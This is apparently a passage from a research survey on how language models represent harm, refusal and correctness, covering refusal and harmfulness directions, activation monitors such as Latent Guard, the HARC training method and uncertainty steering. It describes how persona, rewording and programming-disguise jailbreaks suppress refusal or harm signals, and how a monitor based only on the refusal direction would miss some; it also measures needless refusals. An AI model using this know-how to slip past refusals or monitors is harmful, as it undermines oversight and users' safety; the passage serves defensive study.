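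Reading harm at the last token of an instruction can also confuse harm with how the instruction ends. Template tokens are the same in every prompt, but instructions end in different tokens, and harmful instructions in a dataset may tend to end differently from harmless ones. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this effect in models with 1 billion parameters from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the instruction's last token explained 97–99% of the variation in projections onto the harmfulness direction. In their data, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction may largely have reflected whether an instruction ended in punctuation. Some signal remained after they removed the effect of the last token.

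This result came from small models and different prompts, so it doesn't show that Zhao and colleagues made the same mistake. But it weakens any evidence that relies only on how activations group at that token. The reply inversion test is less vulnerable, because there is no obvious reason why a direction for punctuation would change the answer about a cake.

### Detecting unsafe requests and needless refusals

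If a model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, a monitor could use that signal to block the request. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the end of the instruction is closer to its activations for harmful or harmless requests. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard correctly identified 75% of the prompts in Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier, identified 17.8%. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused, so a developer could use it to find needless refusals.

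The harmfulness signal changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model responds to a harmful request without erasing the information that the request is harmful. The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do, so a monitor may need examples from each category.

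*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (2026) supports this separation with a different detector. Probes on middle layers identified harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything, even when it then complied. A small detector that combined several layers missed half as many harmful prompts as the model failed to refuse.

High probe accuracy can be misleading, though. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of several models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset for each probe. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets but missed most harmful requests in new datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with one set of harmful questions identified only 29% of the requests in HarmBench, and a probe trained with another set identified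 7.5%.

The researchers then kept the phrasing of harmful requests but made their content harmless, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A Llama probe correctly labelled only about a fifth of these edited requests as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probe labelled 96% of them correctly. The probes also wrongly labelled as harmful 40–80% of harmless questions that contain words like "kill".

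Alarming words often cause needless refusals, so Latent Guard's success on these cases suggests that it uses more than such words. But the harmful requests in its tests may have shared phrasing with the ones used to build it. Edited requests like those of Wang and colleagues would be a useful further test.

### What refusal draws on

A model could base its refusals on harm alone or on a broader moral assessment of the request. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 using matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. He exchanged only the parts of their activations that lie along a set of directions representing moral content. He then measured how much of a full exchange's effect this reproduced on two projections, one onto the refusal direction and one onto a direction for moral judgement.

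With 42 pairs of requests, using 16 directions instead of 1 raised the share reproduced for moral judgement from 0.05 to 0.66. For refusal, the share rose to 0.27 with three directions and then stopped growing. Exchanging only the component along the harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on harm and make little use of the other moral content available to the model. Reblitz-Richardson calls this harm-keyed routing.

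Other models behaved differently:

| Model | Refusal, broad moral content | Moral judgement, broad moral content | Refusal, harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Llama's refusals drew on about as broad a range of moral content as its moral judgements did. This fits the earlier result that ablating Llama's refusal direction damages its moral judgement. Qwen's refusals drew on more than harm, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether the range was as broad as for its moral judgements. There is no comparable result for GPT-OSS, because the only evidence that its refusals depend on harm comes from cosine similarities.

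Even for OLMo-3, the contrast between judgement and refusal is less certain than the averages suggest, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. The experiment also measured projections rather than whether the model refused. About three-quarters of what moved the refusal projection lay outside the moral directions, so most of the input to refusal remains unidentified.

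In GPT-OSS, too, a judgement of harm need not determine whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with arguments that a harmless request was dangerous, it refused in all seven cases. With arguments that a prohibited request was acceptable, it complied in six of ten. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that much of the effect of steering can come through the reasoning trace.

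### Persona and the last stage of refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examines what happens after a model computes a refusal signal. The researchers derived a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions not to be. Adding it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B reduced refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. With the direction added, 56.2% of replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate and 42.2% complied, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

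The researchers then tried to restore refusal in Llama by adding the refusal direction. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona direction, left refusals at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%, and at layers 22 and 24 to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes refusal, but the persona blocks its expression in later layers.

Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%. However, they added the direction at that same layer, so removing it mostly undid their intervention. Removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect, as expected, since that was before the addition. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. By layer 24, removal restored refusals to only 49.8%, presumably because the persona had already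 affected other parts of the activation.

The experiment shows that a disturbance in late layers can override a refusal signal from earlier ones. It is weaker evidence that persona normally controls refusal, because the researchers chose where the disturbance began and made it strong enough to turn most replies into nonsense. Changing the persona with a prompt alone would be a more natural test.

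### Training both signals to respond

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak can work by suppressing either one. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of successful attack at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. Prompts that reworded the request did the opposite. Prompts that disguised the request as a programming task suppressed both.

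The harm signal often returned once the model began to answer. In the first two kinds of attack, activations during the reply resembled those for openly harmful answers. The researchers describe this as the model recognising what it is writing. But the signal may return simply because the reply contains harmful text, since the direction comes from contrasting harmful text with harmless text. They also plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signal was strongest, so the plot doesn't show the typical signal.

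HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method meant to close this gap. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. Training reduces one of two losses, depending on the request:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$
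$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Both cosines should be at least the margin $m$ for harmful requests and at most zero for harmless ones. The method applies the same losses to activations during the reply. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones, and a last term trains it to refuse harmful requests.

The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is an average over four kinds of jailbreak, needless refusals are measured on the XSTest benchmark, and capability is an average over five benchmarks.

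| Model | Training | Attack success | Needless refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

Most defences that reduce jailbreaks also increase needless refusals, but HARC reduced both. However, the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because ordinary fine-tuning lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless requests. "Coupling" also overstates what the losses require. Each part depends on only one direction, so a model could satisfy them by raising the two signals separately, without making refusal depend on harm. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers.

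HARC helped least against requests disguised as programming tasks, whose success rate in Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. These prompts produced little harm signal for the training to strengthen. Anyone with access to the weights could undo the protection with about 160 harmful training examples. The researchers did not test attacks designed against HARC. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar finding, that the directions for a model's willingness to answer and its judgement of safety are nearly perpendicular. It aligns the two by calculating a change to the weights directly.

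### The name "refusal direction"

For the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, "refusal direction" is a better name than "harm direction" because adding the vector pushed the model towards "No" even when "No" meant that a bomb was safe. But adding the harmfulness direction also causes refusals, so a direction that makes a model refuse isn't necessarily a refusal direction. The contrasting prompts used to find a direction aren't enough to identify it either, because the same prompts can give a harmfulness direction at one token and a refusal direction at another.

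The name "refusal direction" is misleading if it suggests that the projection is the decision to refuse. When attacks reworded a harmful request, the projection was strong but the model answered anyway. The persona attacks on Llama produced a weak projection even though the model still detected the harm, so a monitor that relied only on the refusal direction would miss them.

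## Probes that predict whether a model is right

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations hardly improved its predictions of whether a model's answer was right. It explains this by contrasting correctness with refusal. A model's activations must contain whatever produces a refusal, because refusing is something the model does. Whether an answer is right also depends on facts outside the model, and a model can answer without representing its chance of being right. Many other studies have nevertheless found a correctness direction, which separates cases where a model answers correctly from cases where it doesn't.

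A researcher can ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?", record the activation at the end of the question, and label it by whether the model then answers correctly. Alternatively, the researcher can supply an answer, such as "Sydney", and record the activation at its last token. The label then depends only on the supplied answer, so "Sydney" is labeled wrong even if the model would have answered "Canberra".

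A probe that reads only the question can succeed just by recognising hard questions, such as those about obscure people. If every question comes with one right and one wrong answer, recognising hard questions doesn't help, but the probe may instead pick up on how false answers are worded.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without reference to a particular answer. The predictions were fairly good but got worse on new kinds of task. The same year, Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Marks and Tegmark later computed truth directions from labelled statements. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues read activations at the exact tokens that contain a model's answer,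 which made errors easier to detect. Their classifiers generalised only between tasks that require similar skills, which is evidence against a universal truthfulness direction.

### Before the model answers

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) computed correctness directions for six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model questions from TriviaQA and recorded the activation at the last token of each question. The correctness direction was the difference between the mean activation for questions the model got right and the mean for those it got wrong. They set aside 10,000 questions to choose a layer, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the network.

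They then tested whether the trivia direction could rank other questions by whether the model would answer them correctly. Some asked for the country a city is in, a notable person's birth year or the country that won an Olympic event. Others were short sums or word problems from GSM8K.

They compared the direction with two kinds of predictor that need no access to activations. For the first, stated confidence, they asked each model how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, to answer correctly. For the second, a text-only predictor, they used a separate embedding model to turn each question into a vector, then trained a classifier on these vectors to predict which trivia questions the tested model got right. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

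| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text only (logistic regression) | Text only (decision trees) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

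On trivia, decision trees using the text of the question predicted correctness better than the direction did for all six models. The activations may still contain at least as much information as the text, because the trees are a much more flexible classifier than a difference in means. But the result does show that an AUROC of 0.78 on trivia is no evidence that a model has special access to its own abilities.

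On new kinds of question, the direction did much better than the alternatives, beating both text-only predictors and stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons when GSM8K is excluded. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence on short sums (0.913 against 0.835 for the direction) and a text-only predictor for Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. The text-only predictors had probably learned which trivia subjects a model was bad at, which helps little with questions about birth years. Stated confidence was a weak predictor. For Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, its AUROC was almost exactly 0.50 on several datasets, as it would be if a model gave nearly the same number every time.

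The trivia direction's ranking of questions transferred better than its threshold between "right" and "wrong". On the city questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.840 for Ministral 8B. But with the threshold also taken from trivia, it classified only 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 77% for a direction and threshold computed from city questions. Using the trivia direction to flag likely errors on a new subject would therefore require labelled examples from that subject to set the threshold.

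Computing the direction takes few examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got useful results from about 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. They take this as strong support for the linear representation hypothesis. A more modest explanation is that the average of each class is easy to estimate when the classes are reasonably far apart.

The researchers suggest that the direction represents confidence, but the highest- and lowest-scoring examples would look much the same if it represented how familiar the subject is. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers gave the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and some of the highest-scoring wrong answers missed by only a few years. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" tended to score lowest.

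On GSM8K, neither the trivia direction nor any of the alternatives did much better than guessing. The trivia direction worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the difficulty is more likely to be with problems that take several steps, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe it as a failure on arithmetic. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, whereas Llama-3 70B solved 91% in Arditi and colleagues' tests, so the prompts may have kept the models from writing out their working. A direction computed from GSM8K itself was right 65–67% of the time, compared with 50% for the trivia direction, so the activations do contain some information about success on these problems.

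### Difficulty for people and for the model

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. They read activations at the chat-template tokens after the problem, before the model had written anything. For one set of competition problems, they also had difficulty ratings based on secondary school students' results, so they could test whether a probe for the model's success merely detects problems that everyone finds hard.

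Probes could predict both how hard a problem is for students and how often the model solves it. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. A linear model that used only the frequency of words in the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for students and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model. Much of what makes a problem hard for students is therefore visible in its wording.

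At every level of reasoning effort, the probe for the model's success predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did. The two signals diverged further when the model reasoned for longer, because it then solved more of the problems that students find hard. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer reasoning traces on problems that were hard for students, even when it could usually solve them. Trace length is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model is likely to fail.

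Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers counted a problem as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
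| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still in the activations at high effort but is less linear, since a small neural network recovers much of the linear probe's lost performance. Their other experiment is evidence against this. When they predicted the success rate on the competition problems instead of a yes-or-no outcome, the linear probe's correlation fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

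A simpler explanation for at least part of the decline is that success rates are harder to predict at high effort. The word-frequency model also got worse, from 0.68 to 0.58, although the problems were the same. The failures that remain at high effort may depend more on chance errors during a long reasoning trace, which can't be predicted from the problem alone. Success rates also become harder to rank near the ceiling. With five attempts per problem, only six rates are possible, and a model that rarely fails gets the highest rate on most problems.

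Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to decide which of several models should handle each problem. On one mathematics benchmark, this routing matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort while costing about 70% less. A probe can be useful for routing whether it detects self-knowledge or just recognises hard problems.

### After a supplied answer

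Cho and colleagues trained probes on 11 models, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97. The probes read activations after a supplied answer to one of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, each of which has right and wrong answers. No question appeared in both the training and test sets. Since right and wrong answers follow the same question, the probe can't succeed by recognising difficult questions.

To count how many dimensions the signal needs, they used partial least squares, a method that finds directions one at a time by how strongly they vary with the labels. Performance peaked at between two and eight directions, depending on the model, but the first direction carried most of the signal. It gave AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.93 on its own, and the others added between 0.02 and 0.07. Adding directions beyond the peak made the results worse. In GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62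 with 32.

The paper interprets this decline as evidence that the remaining directions contain no information about correctness. The decline also reflects the amount of training data, since each extra direction gives a classifier another way to fit noise. The best number of directions might be higher with more labelled answers.

Assigning an activation to the nearer of the two class means works as well as a trained probe because the activations for right and wrong answers have similarly shaped distributions with different means. Methods that also model the shape of the distributions did no better, and dividing each class into two or three clusters lowered the AUROC by 1.3 to 2.4 points. Estimating the means also takes little data. In GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the value obtained with the full dataset.

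Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. Adding a multiple of it while Qwen2-7B answered held-out TruthfulQA questions lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Results were similar in five other models, so the direction has a modest influence on answers. Removing the direction reduced detection to chance, which shows that the probe depended on it but doesn't establish that the model did.

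Another method, distributed alignment search, looks for the smallest set of dimensions that carries the causal effect. It learns a subspace in which swapping the components of a right and a wrong example should reverse the prediction. In five models, the best subspaces had one to five dimensions.

### When transfer is worse than guessing

The TruthfulQA probes performed poorly on other datasets. Cho and colleagues tested eight models on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The average AUROC across these datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, although probes trained on each dataset separately worked much better. On HaluEval, a set of hallucinated and correct answers, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47.

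An AUROC of 0.18 isn't a failure to find a signal. It means that the probe ranks answers fairly reliably, but in the wrong order, so reversing its score would give 0.82. Let $r$ be the probe's direction, $\delta$ the mean of the right answers minus the mean of the wrong ones in the new dataset, and $\sigma_r$ the spread of each class along $r$. The AUROC formula for two normal classes with the same spread then becomes

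$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r^\top \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_r}\right).$$

This is below 0.5 whenever $r^\top\delta$ is negative, which happens if something that accompanies right answers in the training data accompanies wrong answers in the new data. For example, if right answers are more cautious than wrong ones in the training data but less cautious in the new data, a probe that relies partly on caution will push the new data's ranking the wrong way. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, the word "not" similarly reversed the relation between truth and probability.

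A probe can score below chance on another dataset even if the two datasets' directions aren't opposites. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.08 in absolute value. A probe trained and tested on HaluEval reached an AUROC of 0.99, which under the same assumptions puts the class means about 3.3 standard deviations apart. If the cosine were −0.08 and the spread equal in every direction, the means would be 0.26 standard deviations apart the wrong way along the TruthfulQA probe's direction, for an AUROC of 0.43. An AUROC as low as 0.18 would require only about a fifth as much spread along that direction, which is possible because activations vary far more along some directions than others.

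Training on several datasets helped some models a great deal. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. Mistral 7B improved most, from 0.39 to 0.81. Joint training tends to cancel out cues that point in different directions in different datasets, leaving what the datasets share. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. They are both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so it is unclear which difference matters.

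The variety of the training questions also seems to matter for probes that read only the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions computed from their narrower datasets were mostly perpendicular, except those for cities and notable people. The trivia direction, which came from questions on many subjects, transferred best. Of the six models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had directions that transferred well between the most datasets, but one large model is not enough to establish a trend with model size.

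### What a model's outputs already show

A developer who wants to catch wrong answers can often do so without reading activations. One measure, P(True), asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability it gives to "Yes". Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Semantic entropy instead samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

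$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If a model answers "Sydney" four times and "Canberra" once, the entropy is 0.50. If it answers "Sydney" all five times, the entropy is 0, although every answer is wrong.

Confident mistakes like this are common on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. In four models, output-based measures had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 on this dataset, while the probes of Cho and colleagues reached 0.80 to 0.94. The method of Burns and colleagues, which uses no labels, scored 0.54 to 0.85. Activations had a large advantage only on TruthfulQA. On science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about the same as the 0.91 to 0.97 from activations.

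The researchers trained the probe on labels showing which answers were right, so it may have learned to recognise what a popular misconception sounds like. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model knows the truth about these misconceptions but states the falsehood anyway. Length and exact wording don't explain the result, since a probe that used only the answer's length got an AUROC of just 0.54, and the trained probes still worked on paraphrases. But the probes could still be recognising misconceptions, because paraphrasing changes only the wording. The poor transfer from TruthfulQA also suggests that much of what the probe detects is specific to this kind of falsehood.

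Activations can still improve predictions when combined with outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested how much adding activations improved a predictor that used several output measures, in a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 in Qwen and 0.060 in Llama. On questions about whether an identifier exists in a database, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero.

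Activations alone detected errors better on the database questions than on the multiple-choice ones, but adding them to other signals helped less there. For Qwen, knowing which identifier was involved was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98, so activations could add almost nothing. A probe's AUROC alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the probe would add to signals that are easier to obtain.

### What the text already shows

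Some of the information in activations comes from the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared a probe with predictors that used only features of the prompt, such as its subject and the kind of question. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these predictors overall, but 2.5 points less accurate on questions about obscure facts. Both differences were within the noise. The comparison is strict because the kind of question was already a strong clue to its difficulty: the model's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 62% across categories.

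Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried harder than most to rule out such explanations. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, which runs the same layers several times for each token. In the main test, Kirin used synthetic logic questions and read activations partway through the model's reasoning, between the points where the two usual designs read them.

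Earlier versions of the study read everything up to the line that contained the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore ran a new test that used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and excluded responses in which a detector found an answer by that point. These are the results for the first set of questions:

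| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the tokens written so far | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reading the text | 0.552 |
| Word frequencies in the text | 0.641 |
| Proof depth and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Probe on activations | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large reading the text | 0.770 |

DeBERTa, a separate language model with no access to Ouro's activations, predicted Ouro's success about as well as the probe did. The probe's AUROC alone is therefore not evidence that the activations contain information unavailable elsewhere. But DeBERTa's result depended on how Kirin labelled the responses. Ouro sometimes gave more than one final answer, and when Kirin labelled each response by the first instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777.

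A test on a second set of 1,164 questions measured how much of the probe's signal reflected question difficulty. Token probabilities combined with six facts about the question, such as its length and the depth of the proof, gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe alone gave 0.683. Adding the probe to the other predictors raised their AUROC by 0.053 to 0.734, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain from −0.006 to 0.109. The activations may therefore carry information beyond difficulty across questions, but the result is inconclusive because the interval includes zero.

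The probe wasn't only recognising hard questions, because it scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. But a classifier using word frequencies did just as well, at 75%. Across all 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer would come earlier than the right one, and only 52% of the time otherwise. It seems to detect reasoning that is about to rush to a conclusion, and the text also shows signs of this.

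The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K and in a related model, so the positive result comes from one model and one kind of logic puzzle. The signal helped decide when the model should withhold an answer. But once several answers to a question were available, their level of agreement was so informative that the early probe added nothing measurable. Steering along the probes' directions also did not improve the model's answers.

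In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) compared a probe trained on a model's own activations with probes trained on the activations of other models reading the same questions. Each probe predicted whether the first model would answer correctly. On standard tests, the model's own activations gave no advantage. The researchers suggest that this is because models tend to get the same questions right, so the informative questions are those that some models get right and others get wrong.

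Another model's activations may work so well partly because they also reflect how widely known a fact is. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination. One kind produces activations that form their own clusters and is easy to detect, while the other produces activations that largely overlap with those of factual answers, so standard detectors miss it.

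This appears to conflict with the TruthfulQA results, where probes had their largest advantage on confident mistakes. But the researchers trained those probes on hundreds of labelled misconceptions and supplied the answers that the probes classified. The probes also transferred poorly, so there is little reason to expect them to detect unfamiliar kinds of confident mistakes.

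## Steering how much uncertainty a model expresses

A model can state a wrong answer as assertively as a right one, even when a probe on its activations would flag the answer as a likely error. Steering can change the tone directly. To judge whether the new tone is better, researchers have to measure separately how much doubt the model's words express and how much its answers vary when asked the same question repeatedly.

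### Doubt in the words and spread in the answers

Ji and colleagues define expressed uncertainty from the listener's side. If a model gives the reply $U$ to the question $C$, and the reply puts forward the claim $P$, then the expressed uncertainty is

$$v = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C),$$

where the probability is the one a listener would give the claim after hearing the reply. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore expresses more uncertainty than "Bournemouth", although both name the same town.

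Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread across groups that share a meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a simple way to form the groups. A separate language model checks whether each new answer and a member of an existing group imply each other. If they do, the answer joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. With $K$ answers, the entropy runs from 0, when all of them have the same meaning, to $\ln K$, when no two do. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by $\ln K$ to get a score between 0 and 1.

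The two measures can disagree in either direction. Ji and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 which famous piece the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains and sampled ten answers. All ten had different meanings, so the entropy was $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Only one named "Flight of the Bumblebee", and several of the others were stated as fact, including one that credited the opera to a "Nikanor Villamil". The opposite happened when the model was asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding. It replied ten times that it didn't know, which expressed great doubt, but the entropy was 0 because all ten replies meant the same thing. Those replies were reasonable, so this disagreement shows a flaw in entropy as a measure of uncertainty.

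A repeated mistake has an entropy of 0 as well. For example, the model kept calculating "a third divided by a half" as 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. Ten samples also give a noisy estimate, since a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it ten times in a row. The grouping is sometimes wrong too. On a question about when McDonald's sold its millionth burger, it put 1954 and 1955 in the same group. Some versions of semantic entropy weight each answer by the probability the model gives it, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that small perturbations of the model can change these probabilities greatly.

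### Hedging and declining

Ji and colleagues used a difference-in-means direction to raise and lower the uncertainty expressed by Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. From the middle layers onward, the activations for uncertain and certain questions formed separate clusters. The directions from the three question sets were similar, which helps explain why the TriviaQA direction also worked on the other two.

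The researchers also scored doubt with a separate embedding model instead of a language model. Each answer's score was its similarity to a list of phrases such as "I simply don't know". The direction computed from these scores steered Llama in the same way.

The direction probably reflects the difference between declining and answering more than the difference between hedged and plain answers. The scoring instructions gave the maximum uncertainty score, 1, to any answer that avoided the question, while an example that began "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scored only 0.4. For their correction experiments, Ji and colleagues built the uncertain set from questions that averaged at least 0.9 and the certain set from those that averaged at most 0.05. A question could hardly average 0.9 unless the model declined to answer it nearly every time.

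One of their examples fits this reading. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River, the unsteered model correctly named the Harlem River. At a steering strength of 0.70, it expressed uncertainty but still named the Harlem. At 1.4, it responded that it was unable to verify the name.

### Matching the wording to semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to add doubt where a model's answers varied more than its wording suggested. They steered only on questions that a detector had flagged as likely errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strength for a question $x$ was

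$$\alpha(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{H(x)}{\ln 10} - v(x)\right),$$

where $H$ is the semantic entropy of ten answers and $v$ is the expressed uncertainty. The other models used the same rule with a different limit on the strength.

The table gives percentages of questions, averaged over the three question sets. Before steering, hedged wrong answers were so rare that the researchers ignored them.

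| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | about 0 → 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | about 0 → 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | about 0 → 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | about 0 → 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Steering loses some correct answers because entropy is a noisy measure of uncertainty. When the model was asked who won the 2013 Grand National, the sampled answers that Ji and colleagues print all gave the right horse, Auroras Encore. But the answers differed on details such as the jockey and the finishing time, and the entropy was 1.83, or 79% of the maximum. After steering, the model replied that it had no access to real-time data.

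### Better calibration or more caution

In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. Of these, 3.4 points became hedged errors and 6.7 became declined questions, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. The model also declined questions it had previously answered correctly, which added 2.1 points to the rise in declined questions. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, 8.5 of the 13.5 points became hedged errors.

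The additional questions Llama declined were disproportionately ones it would have answered incorrectly. It lost 2.1 points of correct answers, compared with about 5.3 if it had declined the same number of additional questions at random. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 60% to 64%. This was mostly due to semantic entropy, which helped determine where to steer and how strongly.

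Ji and colleagues also replaced the direction with random vectors of the same size on the flagged questions. Llama's confident errors still fell, from 32.4% to 28.0% on average, which is more than two-fifths of the full reduction. On TriviaQA, random vectors lowered the rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as well as the direction, which lowered it to 19.0%. The direction was clearly better on the other two sets. Some of the benefit therefore comes from any disturbance to the model on questions where its answers are unstable.

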